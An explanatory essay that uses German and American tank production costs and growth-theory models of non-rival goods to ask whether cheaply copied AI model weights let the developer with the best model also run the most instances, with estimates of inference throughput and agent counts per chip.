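# Does near-free copying of AI models turn quality into quantity?

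## Tigers, Shermans and the argument about copied software

Armies trade quality against quantity when they buy equipment. A better tank takes more steel, machining and labour, so a fixed budget buys fewer of them. AI may be an exception, because a developer can copy a trained model for almost nothing and run the copies on all the chips it has. Whoever has the best model may therefore also be able to run the most copies.

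Two tanks of the Second World War show the usual trade-off between quality and quantity. Germany built 1,347 Tiger I heavy tanks between August 1942 and August 1944, while the United States built 49,234 M4 Sherman medium tanks between February 1942 and July 1945. Tank for tank, the Tiger was better. The German army estimated that the Sherman's 75 mm gun could not penetrate the Tiger's front armour at any range, and could penetrate its side armour only from within about 100 metres.

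That is some 37 Shermans for every Tiger, but the price of a Tiger explains only a small part of the gap. The American war economy was much larger than Germany's. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reprints estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, formerly of the US War Production Board, that the United States produced $42 billion of combat munitions in 1944 and Germany $17 billion, both at American prices. Germany also spent money on other tanks, including about 8,500 medium Panzer IVs. A fairer test of the tradeoff would compare two tanks bought by the same country and priced in the same currency.

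Panzerworld's *Product Prices*, drawn from reference works on German weapons and a 1945 US Army price guide, lists the Tiger at 250,800 Reichsmarks without weapons, optics or radio, and the Panzer IV at 103,462 without weapons. One Tiger therefore cost about as much as 2.4 Panzer IVs. Globe at War's *Panzerkampfwagen VI Ausführung E "Tiger" at Kursk* puts the ratio at three to one, but it compares a fully outfitted Tiger, at nearly 300,000 Reichsmarks, with what looks like the price of a Panzer IV without its gun. With the gun, a Panzer IV cost 115,962, which makes the ratio about two and a half. The price gap between American heavy and medium tanks was smaller. A heavy M26 Pershing cost $81,324, and a late Sherman with a 76 mm gun and the same type of track cost $51,066.

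Comparing the Tiger and the Sherman in dollars is much less reliable, because the result depends on which Tiger price and exchange rate one uses. Panzerworld values the Reichsmark at 40 to 50 US cents, and its Tiger prices range from 250,800 Reichsmarks for a stripped tank to the 645,000 that Germany quoted to Japan. This puts the price of a Tiger between about $100,000 and $320,000, or the price of two to nearly seven Shermans.

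The exchange rate was not a market price either. Germany had controlled foreign exchange since 1931, and Tribe (2001), in *The 1948 Currency Reform*, describes the country as having no regular price formation from the mid-1930s until the reform. Panzerworld's *Currency Exchange Rates* records that Germany set the rates in occupied countries in its own favour. Relative prices also differed between countries. Harrison notes that Soviet weapons were expensive and Soviet conscripts cheap by the standards of the other powers, so no single rate would have been right for both. Comparing hours of labour would avoid the currency problem if the figures were reliable. But the 300,000 hours usually given for a Tiger, against 48,000 for a Sherman, appear in a 1943 German crew manual that also priced the tank at 800,000 Reichsmarks. Bruce Newsome, who has written on the Tiger's costs, regards the manual's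 high figures as propaganda aimed at the crews.

The tradeoff itself is one line of arithmetic. With a budget B and a unit cost c, an army gets

N = B / c

tanks. At the German prices, 25.08 million Reichsmarks buys 100 Tigers or 242 Panzer IVs, so the buyer of Tigers pays for quality with 142 tanks. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how much more a Tiger can do. Call the worth of one tank q, and suppose for simplicity that the worth of several tanks adds up. The whole force is then worth qB/c, and the better tank pays only if q rises by a larger factor than c. A Tiger had to do the work of at least 2.4 Panzer IVs.

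Both sides made their choices under this constraint. Harrison's *The economics of World War II* (1998) describes Germany as a medium-sized industrial power that put quality first because it could not compete in quantity, and the Allies as unable to make better guns, ships or aircraft but able to make more of them. Historians dispute how far numbers decided the war. Sabin's *Why the Allies Won the Air War, 1939-1945* contrasts Paul Kennedy and John Ellis, who held that Allied industrial superiority made Axis defeat all but inevitable, with Richard Overy, who held that the Allies could have lost. The comparison with software depends only on the cost relation, which held for every Tiger built.

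### Models, training and inference

The AI models discussed here are programs that take in text, and often images, and produce text in reply. Most of a model's behaviour comes from its weights, and very little from rules that a programmer wrote. The weights are a huge collection of numbers that determine how the program turns an input into an output. They are stored in a set of computer files, and copying the model means copying those files.

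Training sets the model's weights. The developer starts with weights that encode nothing useful and runs enormous amounts of text through the program. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the program gets better at predicting what comes next. Further rounds of training reward useful answers and completed tasks. Training takes a great deal of arithmetic, called compute, which is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training compute to pick out models that may pose "systemic risks". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, treats training compute as a useful proxy for what a model can do, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher on tests.

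Once training ends, the developer can run the model without changing its weights further. This is called inference. The model produces its output in tokens, units of text a little shorter than an English word on average, and each new token requires another pass of arithmetic through the weights. Inference therefore uses compute every time, however often the model has run before. A long report takes more compute than a short answer, and any reasoning the model writes out before it answers takes compute too.

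An instance is one running session of a model, doing one piece of work. If a thousand people query the same model at once, a thousand instances are running. One copy of the weights, loaded onto a group of chips, can serve many instances at the same time. Some instances work as agents, which carry out many-step tasks with little human help, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment.

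"Compute" also means the capacity to do all this arithmetic, which people often count in chips. This capacity is the expensive part. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). An AI developer has a limited budget, as an army does, and the copying argument is a claim about what that budget buys.

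### The copying argument in five premises

Military analysts have begun to ask whether AI changes the trade-off between quality and quantity, one of the four competitions covered in RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. The mechanism behind the copying argument, though, comes from economics. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) starts from the fact that a leading model at the time commonly took tens of thousands of chips to train, while a running instance needed only a few dozen. Because the developer trains once and can then run any number of copies, it can justify spending far more on one model than anyone could spend on educating one person. Better methods make both human and AI workers more productive, but the owner of AI workers can also duplicate the best of them.

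Erdil and Besiroglu ask how an economy of AI workers would grow. They don't consider a rival, and for most of their essay they set aside what happens to prices as AI output rises. To claim that one side is ahead, one must also assume that the other side lacks the model and that the additional work makes a difference in a market or a war. The full argument for that claim has five premises.

1. Another copy of the model costs almost nothing and loses no quality. The copy has the same weights, number for number, so it can do whatever the original can. Economists call such a good non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once without using it up. The drawings for a tank are non-rival as well, but an army cannot fight with drawings, and each tank needs its own steel. An instance needs chips in much the same way. The difference is that the chips can be old ones. A data centre that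 runs last year's model can switch to this year's when its owner loads a new file, provided the new model fits on the same hardware. No repair depot could turn a Panzer IV into a Tiger.

2. A unit of work from the better model costs no more than from a worse one. A unit of work might be a translated report or a repaired piece of software, and its cost is the compute that the model uses to produce it. If the better model needed 2.4 times as much compute for each report, chips that had turned out 100 reports a day would now turn out about 42, and the AI developer would be back in the position of the German army. The Tiger, incidentally, was costly to keep as well as to build. To replace one inner road wheel, a crew might have to take off nine others first.

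3. Twice as many instances do about twice the useful work. Epoch AI's essay builds this into its mathematics as an assumption: with the model held fixed, doubling the compute for inference doubles the output. Military theory has had to make assumptions of the same sort. The engineer F. W. Lanchester proposed in 1916 that fighting power in the air grows with the square of the number of aircraft engaged, which would make numbers worth even more than simple addition implies. Sabin thinks Lanchester was wrong, partly because aircraft in large formations got in one another's way.

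4. The rival cannot have the copy. Cheap copying helps a thief as much as an owner. In the fighting near Leningrad where the Tiger first saw action, one of the tanks stuck in swampy ground and the Germans had to abandon it. The Soviets captured it largely intact and used it to prepare countermeasures, but they had gained a single tank and some knowledge. A rival that obtains a file of weights can run as many instances as its own chips allow.

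5. The work becomes economic or military strength without waiting on something scarce. A Tiger was of little use without a crew that could handle it. In May 1943 the German army's 501st Heavy Panzer Battalion blamed its breakdowns on badly trained drivers, and more tanks from the factory would not have helped with that. An AI model might turn out a thousand designs for a new drug in an afternoon, and those designs would still need a laboratory to test them.

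If all five hold, a lead in quality is also a lead in numbers. The arithmetic shows why. Let F be the cost of training a model and v the cost of one unit of work from it. A developer with budget B then gets

N = (B − F) / v

units of work. Extra quality raises F, which the developer pays once. For the tank, extra quality raises c, and the army pays it again with every tank it orders. (Tanks have design costs too, of course, but those come on top of the higher price per tank.)

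Suppose a developer has $10 billion and can train either a decent model for $500 million or a better one for $1 billion. The premise is that the better model costs no more to run, so let both do a unit of work for one dollar. After training, the developer can buy 9.5 billion units of work from the decent model or 9 billion from the better one. Doubling the spending on training therefore reduces the number of units by about 5%, whereas an army that doubles the price of its tank can buy only half as many with the same budget.

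A rival might have the same number of chips as the leader but a weaker model, which needs three attempts to get a typical job right where the leader's needs one. If an attempt takes the same amount of computing on both models, the leader finishes three jobs for each one the rival finishes, and the rival would need three times as many chips to match it. To the rival's customers or generals, this looks the same as being outnumbered three to one by models no better than its own. The weaker model will fail at some jobs however many attempts it makes, while the leader can put as many capable instances on those jobs as its chips can run.

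## Rival and non-rival goods in growth theory

The first premise of the copying argument relies on the idea of non-rival goods, which the economist Paul Romer put at the centre of growth theory in 1990. Growth theory is the branch of economics that explains why living standards rise over decades. Romer's main subject was how whole economies get richer rather than how one competitor gains a lead over another, but his reasoning still helps to separate the part of an AI system that its owner can copy for almost nothing from the part that costs money every time.

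A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents anyone else from using it at the same time. A litre of petrol is rival, and so is an hour of a doctor's time. Pythagoras's theorem is non-rival, since any number of builders can use it at once. Excludability is a separate property. A good is excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it, which depends on the law and on technology such as encryption. Romer (1990), in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, gives examples of all four combinations. (A nonconvexity, in this context, is roughly a case where producing more makes each unit cheaper.)

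| | Excludable | Hard to exclude others from |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | A car | A parking space at a shopping centre |
| Non-rival | Copy-protected software | Basic science, such as the physics behind the transistor |

Theft affects the owners of rival and non-rival goods differently. Someone whose car is stolen can no longer drive it. Romer mentions a firm that had illicitly acquired General Electric's drawings and metal formulas for turbine blades and was using them to make replacement blades. General Electric, which said it had invested more than $200 million in the designs, lost only its exclusive hold on them, since it still had the drawings and could go on making blades.

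A model's weights belong in the bottom row, with copy-protected software if the developer keeps them secret, or further right, close to basic science, if the developer publishes them, as with open-weight models.

### Doubling the factory but not the design

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, imagines a firm that spends 10,000 engineering hours designing a 20-megabyte hard disk drive. The firm then builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it can build an identical factory and hire another 100 workers. It doesn't need another 10,000 engineering hours, because both factories can use the same design.

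Now suppose that the firm had spent 20,000 hours on the design and come up with a 30-megabyte drive, which the same factory and workers could make just as easily. With two factories and 200 workers, it would produce 200,000 of the better drives, or 6 million megabytes. The firm has doubled everything, including the engineering, and its output has tripled. (Romer's article prints these totals as trillions of megabytes, apparently a slip for trillions of bytes.)

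In symbols, let X stand for all the rival inputs, such as factories, workers and materials, and let A stand for the non-rival ones, here the design. F(X, A) is the output that they produce together. If the firm multiplies its rival inputs by some factor λ greater than 1 and keeps the same design, then

F(λX, A) = λF(X, A)

Economists call this constant returns to scale. If the firm also multiplies what it puts into A, and a better design is worth anything at all, then

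F(λX, λA) > λF(X, A)

which is increasing returns. With λ = 2, the disk-drive firm goes from 2 million megabytes to 4 million by the first route and to 6 million by the second.

The first equation rests on logic more than measurement, because a process should give the same result again if someone reproduces every relevant condition. X therefore has to include every rival input, even awkward ones like a good site or a gifted manager. Some economists objected that such inputs are in fixed supply, so nobody can double everything. Romer replied that the equation describes what one plant would produce if its inputs doubled, for example because the firm took them from another plant. Likewise, a shortage of chips or electricity would limit how many instances a developer can run, but it would not make the equation wrong.

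### Who pays for the design

Increasing returns are a problem for perfect competition, the textbook market in which no seller can influence the price. Competition in such a market pushes the price down to marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit. The developer in the earlier example spends $1 billion on training and then one dollar of compute on each unit of work. If it charges one dollar, its revenue covers only the compute, and it loses the $1 billion however much it sells. Its average cost falls towards one dollar as it sells more but always stays above it, so to break even it must charge about $1.11 per unit on 9 billion units, or about $1.01 on 90 billion.

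Under constant returns to rival inputs, a firm that pays each input for the output that one more unit of it would add uses up all its revenue and can't pay for the design. In many industries, economists can keep the assumption of perfect competition by assuming a large number of small firms, each operating at the size that minimizes its average cost. But a firm with a non-rival design has no such size, because spreading the design cost over more sales always lowers the average cost.

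Earlier growth models treated designs as free gifts or had the government pay for them, which left no role for companies that invent things for profit. Romer instead gave inventors some market power. A patent or trade secret lets them charge more than marginal cost, and new inventors keep entering until the margins only just repay the cost of inventing. An AI developer that has to recover its training costs from customers must likewise charge more than it costs to run the model, which it can do only while competitors lack an equally good model.

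*Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (Cunningham, 2026) uses a small model to separate the size of output from the question of who keeps it. (LLMs are large language models, which produce text.) In a numerical example, 101 people each have an hour to work, and the best recipe for a product yields one unit an hour while the second-best yields half a unit. The owner of the best recipe hires the other 100 people at a wage of half a unit, the most that the second-best producer could afford to pay, and keeps the other half. Total output is 101 units and the owner's profit is 50. If everyone learns the best recipe, output is still 101 units, but wages rise to a full unit and the profit disappears.

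Non-rivalry lets all the available labour use the best recipe, and exclusivity gives its owner an advantage. The copying argument depends on both, because a model that anyone could run would make the world richer without putting its developer ahead. Cunningham expects developers to restrict access to models that make new discoveries, since a discovery is worth far more to a sole owner. Even with perfect secrecy, the owner can lose this advantage when somebody invents something better. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this as a form of depreciation, in which a file of weights loses value as competitors improve their models, even though the file doesn't wear out.

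### More researchers, harder ideas

So far A has been a single design. In Romer's theory of growth, A is the whole economy's stock of useful ideas, and the theory adds a rule for how that stock grows. In the 1990 version, its growth rate is proportional to research effort, so a constant number of researchers produces steady growth forever. The economist Charles Jones found that this rule did not fit the facts. It implies that growth should have sped up as research effort increased, but Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, explains that productivity growth has stayed fairly stable while the resources devoted to research have risen enormously.

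Jones's version allows ideas to become harder to find:

growth rate of A = θR / A<sup>β</sup>

R is the number of researchers, θ is a constant, and β measures how quickly the difficulty rises as ideas accumulate. Setting β to zero gives Romer's rule back. If β is positive, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. To keep the growth rate steady, R must grow as fast as A<sup>β</sup>, which means that in the long run

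growth rate of A = n / β

where n is the growth rate of the number of researchers. Income per person then grows at σn/β, where σ measures how strongly ideas raise output.

This result requires non-rivalry. A computer makes one worker more productive, so an economy with twice as many workers needs twice as many computers to give each worker the same benefit. A single new spreadsheet program can serve every worker. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and a larger population can make everyone richer by supplying more researchers.

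The best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find comes from computer chips. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculate that the regular doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Jones reports their estimates of β as about 1/4 for semiconductors, 1 for data on individual firms and 3 for the economy as a whole. With a β of 3, ten times as many researchers would eventually raise the stock of ideas by a factor of only about 2.2, the cube root of ten.

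EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from a US think tank, describes a study that challenges this reading. Using more than four decades of data on American firms, Teresa Fort and colleagues found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to, that ideas still help firms grow about as much as before, and that other trends, common to all firms, have slowed growth. If that is right, the β of 3 for the whole economy partly measures something else. One possibility the essay raises is that good ideas now spread more slowly from the leading firms to the rest.

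The number of human researchers cannot grow faster than the population forever, but the number of AI researchers might do so for a long time, since a developer could add more by running more copies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies a Jones-type model to this possibility, with a β of 2.4 and a discount for the difficulty of doing research in parallel. In the model, 4% annual growth in researchers gives 1.25% annual growth in productivity, roughly the historical pace. If AI instead multiplies the effective number of researchers by five every year for a decade, productivity rises about fiftyfold, as much as in 300 years of ordinary progress.

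The fivefold growth is an assumption, and the huge result depends heavily on it. The number of researchers rises almost ten-million-fold over the decade, but the difficulty of finding ideas offsets most of that increase. The calculation also treats AI as a substitute for the whole research process, whereas Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the large gains only after AI has automated nearly all of the weak links in production.

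### Data and trained algorithms

Data is also non-rival, since any number of firms can train on the same million labelled photographs. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, argue that sharing data widely could bring large gains, but that firms may hoard it because they fear a competitor would use it to replace them. In their model, giving consumers the rights to the data comes close to the best outcome, because people then weigh their privacy against the money they could make by selling to several firms.

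The 2018 draft of the paper distinguishes ideas, which are instructions for making something, from data, which is an ingredient. For a self-driving car, the recordings of expert drivers are data, and the program trained on them is an idea. Jones and Tonetti note that the developer could throw the recordings away once training is over. By this definition, the weights of an AI model are also an idea and belong in A.

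Data adds only slightly to increasing returns in their model. Output is D<sup>η</sup>L, where D is data and L is labour, and the draft puts η between 0.03 and 0.14. If η is 0.1, doubling labour doubles output, and doubling data as well multiplies it by 2.14. In Romer's disk-drive example, by comparison, doubling every input except design effort doubles output, and doubling design effort as well triples it.

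### The Tiger's drawings and the Tiger's crew

The Tiger's drawings were non-rival, but everything else needed to build and operate the tank was rival, including the steel, machine tools, labour and crew. Doubling the number of Tigers meant doubling all of these rival inputs, as the first equation implies. German tank production therefore had increasing returns in Romer's sense, but Germany still built only 1,347 Tigers.

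So being non-rival doesn't by itself free AI models from the tradeoff between quality and quantity, because a design that is free to copy can still require expensive inputs. In Romer's example, the same factory and workers produced both the better disk drive and the worse one. The better tank, however, needed more steel and labour than the Panzer IV for each one built. The second premise of the copying argument, that a better model costs no more to run per unit of work, is a bet that AI models resemble the disk drive.

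The German army could print the Tiger tank's manual for every crew, because instructions are non-rival. But it had to train each driver separately, and a trained driver could drive only one tank at a time. The driver's skill was therefore a rival input, part of X along with the steel.

Romer makes the same distinction by contrasting a design with the ability to add, which has limits that a design does not. A person who can add can't be in two places or solve many problems at once. Teaching a second person takes as many resources as teaching the first, and the skill is lost when the person dies.

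### Skill as a file

With AI, some of the skill moves from X to A. This happened before on a small scale. A pocket calculator can add, and its design is as easy to copy as any other. Its engineers could write down the rules of addition, but people can't write down the rules for much of what they know how to do. An experienced customer-service agent may calm an angry caller without being able to explain how. AI developers get around this by training models on examples of the work.

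Cullen, Li and Li (2025) describe in *Labor as Capital* how AI changes who owns skill. An employer used to rent expertise by paying the people who had it. If the employer records its best agents' conversations and trains a model on them, it owns an asset that it can use at every site at once. Similarly, Jones and Tonetti point out in *Consumers should own their data* that a thousand hospitals can run the same trained algorithm, but they can't all employ the world's best radiologist at the same time.

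The cost of skilled work changes accordingly. Suppose that teaching one person costs s and that employing the person for a year costs w. In the first year, n skilled workers cost

n(s + w)

If training a model costs S and running one instance for a year costs v, then n instances cost

S + nv

An employer pays to train each worker, but an AI developer pays to train a model only once, however many copies it runs. Blueprints and software have always been cheap to copy, so the best argument for calling AI new is that it makes the broad competence of a trained worker cheap to copy too.

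It is unclear how much competence ends up in the file. Cullen and colleagues surveyed 1,039 American workers, and over 80% said they knew things about dealing with clients and managing projects that their firms' documents and training materials left out. The researchers showed some participants a video explaining that employers can use records of employees' work to train AI, and those participants became less willing to document what they do or accept more monitoring. The survey measured only intentions, so it doesn't show how much knowledge they would actually withhold.

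A more basic objection is that nv still grows with n. Only the weights are non-rival. A running instance occupies chips, and chips busy with one customer's work have less capacity for another's. In Romer's scheme, an AI service resembles a swimming pool, where the owner can admit a second swimmer for almost nothing but must eventually build another pool or accept crowding. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of an economy with advanced AI, makes the same division, treating training as a fixed cost and inference as a recurring one. *AI and the Economy* (2026) blurs this division when it says that developers can often deploy a trained model to millions of users at minimal additional cost. Copying the file does add little cost, but serving millions of users also requires a great many chips.

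In one economic model, the scarcity of compute determines who gets the gains from AI. Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, assume that the same algorithm can run on every unit of compute, while a person can apply their knowledge only in the time they have. But a firm must rent one unit of compute for each person it replaces, and the total supply is fixed. Every firm has access to the algorithm, so no one earns anything from owning it. Competition sets the rent on a unit of compute equal to the share of problems that the AI can solve by itself. If the AI can solve 60% of them, each unit earns 0.6 units of output, and a better algorithm raises the rent. The rent falls to zero if compute is so plentiful that firms run out of uses for it, or if the AI can't do the work without human help.

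The copying argument concerns a better algorithm that one side keeps to itself. Suppose the leader's model solves 90% of problems and everyone else's solves 60%. For each unit of compute, the leader can pay the going rent of 0.6 units of output and keep 0.3. Because the skill is non-rival, the leader can use its model on every chip it controls without training it again. It therefore produces 30 more units of output than the weaker model would with 100 units of compute, and 300 more with 1,000. But the leader still has to get the chips. With 100 units of compute it produces 90 units of output, while a rival running the weaker model on 1,000 units produces 600.

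## What copying costs and how many instances the chips can run

To put its model to work in large numbers, a developer needs copies of the weights and chips to run them on. The copies are very cheap. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has a trillion weights, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes that each one takes up half a byte. The whole model is then 500 gigabytes, about what a laptop's drive can hold. A byte is eight bits, so the file contains 4,000 gigabits, and a network link that carries 100 gigabits a second can move it in

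4,000 / 100 = 40 seconds

Links rarely run at full speed, but a transfer ten times slower would still take less than seven minutes. The first premise of the copying argument therefore holds for the file itself.

Each copy can also be the source of further copies. By the end of 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had sold about 48,000 racks of its GB200 and GB300 chips. A rack is a cabinet of 72 chips wired together so that they can run one model jointly. If every rack that had the file sent it to one that didn't, the number of racks with the model would double every 40 seconds, and all 48,000 would have it in under 11 minutes. (The racks belong to many owners and no single network joins them, so nobody could actually do this.)

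The owner of a data centre can upgrade every machine at once, within a few practical limits. A tank factory, by contrast, needs new tools and retrained workers to switch to a new design, and the switch does not improve the tanks already at the front. German factories built about 55 Tigers a month, and the army's tank fleet improved only as fast as the new Tigers arrived.

Memory is one limit, because the weights have to fit in the chips' fast memory with space left over for the text each instance is working on. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes, and Kimi K2.6 fills less than 4% of it, but smaller machines have less to spare. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion weights, or 800 gigabytes at half a byte each. A server with eight B200 chips, at 192 gigabytes per chip, has about 740 gigabytes left after loading the model. Eight of the newer B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes each,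 have about 1,500 left, so 50% more memory gives twice the space for work. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, a test by a chip research firm, ran 384 agent sessions at once on these chips. The B300s did more work, but the two systems performed about equally after adjusting for the cost of owning and running them.

The type of chip can matter even more. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's own benchmark figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro. One GB300 chip can serve 57.5 agents at once, while one H200, from the previous generation, can serve 1.4. The newer system serves about 24 times as many agents per megawatt. Nvidia has an incentive to choose a test that favors its newer product, but even a much smaller gap would limit how many instances of the new model an owner of old chips could run, though each instance would be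 just as skilled.

The software that runs a model also takes work, because it has to suit the model's design. SemiAnalysis says its benchmark for agents, AgentX, led to more than 70 proposed changes to other groups' software. But once one engineer has fixed a program, everyone can copy the fix, so the work doesn't grow with the number of chips.

In 2026, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers within 48 hours of releasing its next model, Kimi K3, because it had nearly run out of computing power, according to the Chinese technology news article *2亿Agent即将上线，AI计算底座如何接住这场洪流？* (智东西, 2026).

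### What a running instance uses

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. They also store intermediate results for every token in the KV cache, so that they don't have to process the prompt again for each token of the reply. In the second stage, called decoding, the model produces its reply one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must fetch the model's weights and the request's whole KV cache from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

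Kimi K2.6's cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token. An 8,000-token prompt, roughly a dozen pages of text, therefore needs 280 megabytes, and a 128,000-token prompt needs about 4.5 gigabytes. Once the weights are loaded, a GB200 rack has space for the caches of about 46,000 of the short prompts or 2,900 of the long ones. A cache works only with the model that produced it, so when the owner loads a new model, instances in the middle of a task have to process their text again from the beginning.

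A rack can read 576 terabytes a second from its memory, so it can read all 500 gigabytes of the model's weights in 0.87 milliseconds. It has to read them again for every token of a reply. Writing 1,000 tokens therefore moves 500 terabytes from memory to the arithmetic units, a thousand times as much data as was moved to install the model.

Serving many users together spreads this cost. Having fetched the weights, the chips can use them to produce the next token for every user in the batch. Epoch AI works out how long a GB200 rack would take to serve a batch of B users who each send 8,000 tokens and get 1,000 back:

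time to move data = 869 + 0.5B milliseconds

time for arithmetic = 1.5B milliseconds

The rack can do both at once, for example by starting on the next batch's prompts while it decodes the current batch, so the slower of the two sets the pace. The 869 milliseconds are almost entirely spent reading the weights a thousand times, which takes equally long for one user or for hundreds. The rack produces about 11,000 tokens a second with 10 users and 109,000 with 100, so each extra user barely slows it down. At about 870 users, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the data, and output levels off at 667,000 tokens a second. After that, adding users only makes the replies slower for everyone, like adding swimmers to Romer's pool once it is full.

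These equations assume that the chips always run at their rated speeds. To correct for this, Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 real test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same design. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and lost a further 5 milliseconds on each token. Epoch AI's model also includes speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all at once. With these adjustments, a GB200 rack produces about 400,000 output tokens a second. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens a second as the slowest speed that users will tolerate, so the rack can run at most 11,400 instances. That is far more than 870 because the real fixed overheads are larger and it takes more users to spread them.

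### Long prompts

At the end of 2025, all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks together could have produced about 20 billion output tokens a second with short prompts. Those racks made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The total falls to 6 billion with prompts of 25,000 tokens, which are typical when agents write software, and to 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens.

The longest prompts are 16 times as long as the shortest, but output drops by a factor of 40. Most of the drop comes from the extra input, because the chips process 128,000 tokens of input for each 1,000 tokens of output, up from 8,000 with the shortest prompts. Counting both input and output, the fleet's total falls much less, from 160 billion tokens a second to 64 billion. That remaining drop comes from attention, the part of the calculation that relates each token to the ones before it. The work of attention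 grows with the square of the prompt's length, so doubling the length takes about four times as much work.

The figure of 500 million is probably too low for agents, because Epoch AI treats every request as new, while an agent resends the same material at each step with a little added. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, agents account for 7.3 trillion tokens and humans for 1.4 trillion. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that the agents are mostly rereading text. SemiAnalysis likewise describes real agent traffic as long, with many turns and a great deal of reuse. If the cache from the previous step is still in memory, the chips can skip most of the prefill. But they still have to read the whole cache for every new token, and the cache occupies memory even while the agent waits for a web page to load.

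### From tokens to workers

Tokens per second are hard to convert into an amount of work. In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to express the output of GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, in "digital workers". One digital worker does as much in a day as one person, but only on tasks the model can do.

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 produced each day. OpenAI seemed to have inference capacity equivalent to 480,000 H100s, an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. That is enough for about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needed between 100 billion and 600 billion FLOP per token, which gives something like 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from usage. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens a message, plus a quarter more for customers who connect their own software to the model, the total is 20 trillion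 tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

The second step was to decide how many tokens equal a day of human work. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by that gives 80 million workers. But this assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth the same as a token of human thought, and there is no particular reason why the two should be equal.

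The alternative was to look at finished work. METR, a research group, tests AI models on software tasks that it has timed people doing. On tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, so an eight-hour day corresponds to between 0.8 million and 8 million:

19 trillion / 8 million = 2.4 million workers

19 trillion / 0.8 million = 24 million workers

Combining both conversions, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The method based on finished tasks seems sounder, though its evidence comes only from software. Most jobs include things that GPT-5 couldn't do with any number of tokens, so these figures don't mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees.

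At 400,000 tokens a second, a GB200 rack produces 34.6 billion tokens a day, which by the same conversion is the daily output of 4,300 to 43,000 digital workers. Using GPT-5's token counts is reasonable because Kimi K2.6 scores about as well as GPT-5 did on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The short prompts are harder to justify, since an agent partway through a day of programming has usually accumulated far more than 8,000 tokens of context. The figures in the table are Epoch AI's totals divided by the 48,000 racks and converted in the same way.

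| Prompt length (tokens) | Output of all racks (tokens a second) | Output of an average rack (tokens a second) | Digital workers per rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 417,000 | 4,500 to 45,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 1,400 to 14,000 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10,400 | 110 to 1,100 |

Between the two corners of the table, the same rack running the same model is worth either 110 workers or 45,000.

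### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

A year later, Epoch AI's Jason Li made a new estimate by a different route, in a report called *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* An agent, for this purpose, is one session of a model running continuously. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, explain the method, which comes down to one multiplication:

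number of agents = number of chips × agents per chip

Li estimated the number of chips from the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip. Memory makers can't produce enough of it, so it limits how many chips anyone can build. According to Epoch AI, four chip designers took more than 90% of the supply by value in 2025. Li converted the memory shipped or due to ship from 2025 through 2027 into an equivalent number of GB300 chips and multiplied that by the number of agents each chip could run.

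The result is between about 30 million and 170 million agents using frontier models. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40, so an agent that never stops runs for as many hours as 4.2 employees work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that on that basis the agents would match 140 million to 720 million full-time workers. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

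The number of agents depends heavily on the model. The same chips could run 30 to 60 million agents on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or 1.9 billion on the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. If Li used Nvidia's figure of 57.5 DeepSeek agents per chip, 1.9 billion agents would require about 33 million chips, and each chip could run only one to five agents on the frontier models. Epoch AI's earlier calculation for Kimi K2.6 with the longest prompts gives a similar result. An average rack produces 10,400 tokens a second, enough for about 300 instances at 35 tokens a second each, or four per chip. DeepSeek's number is far higher, probably because the model is more efficient, its caches stay in memory, and its agents spend much of their time waiting for tools.

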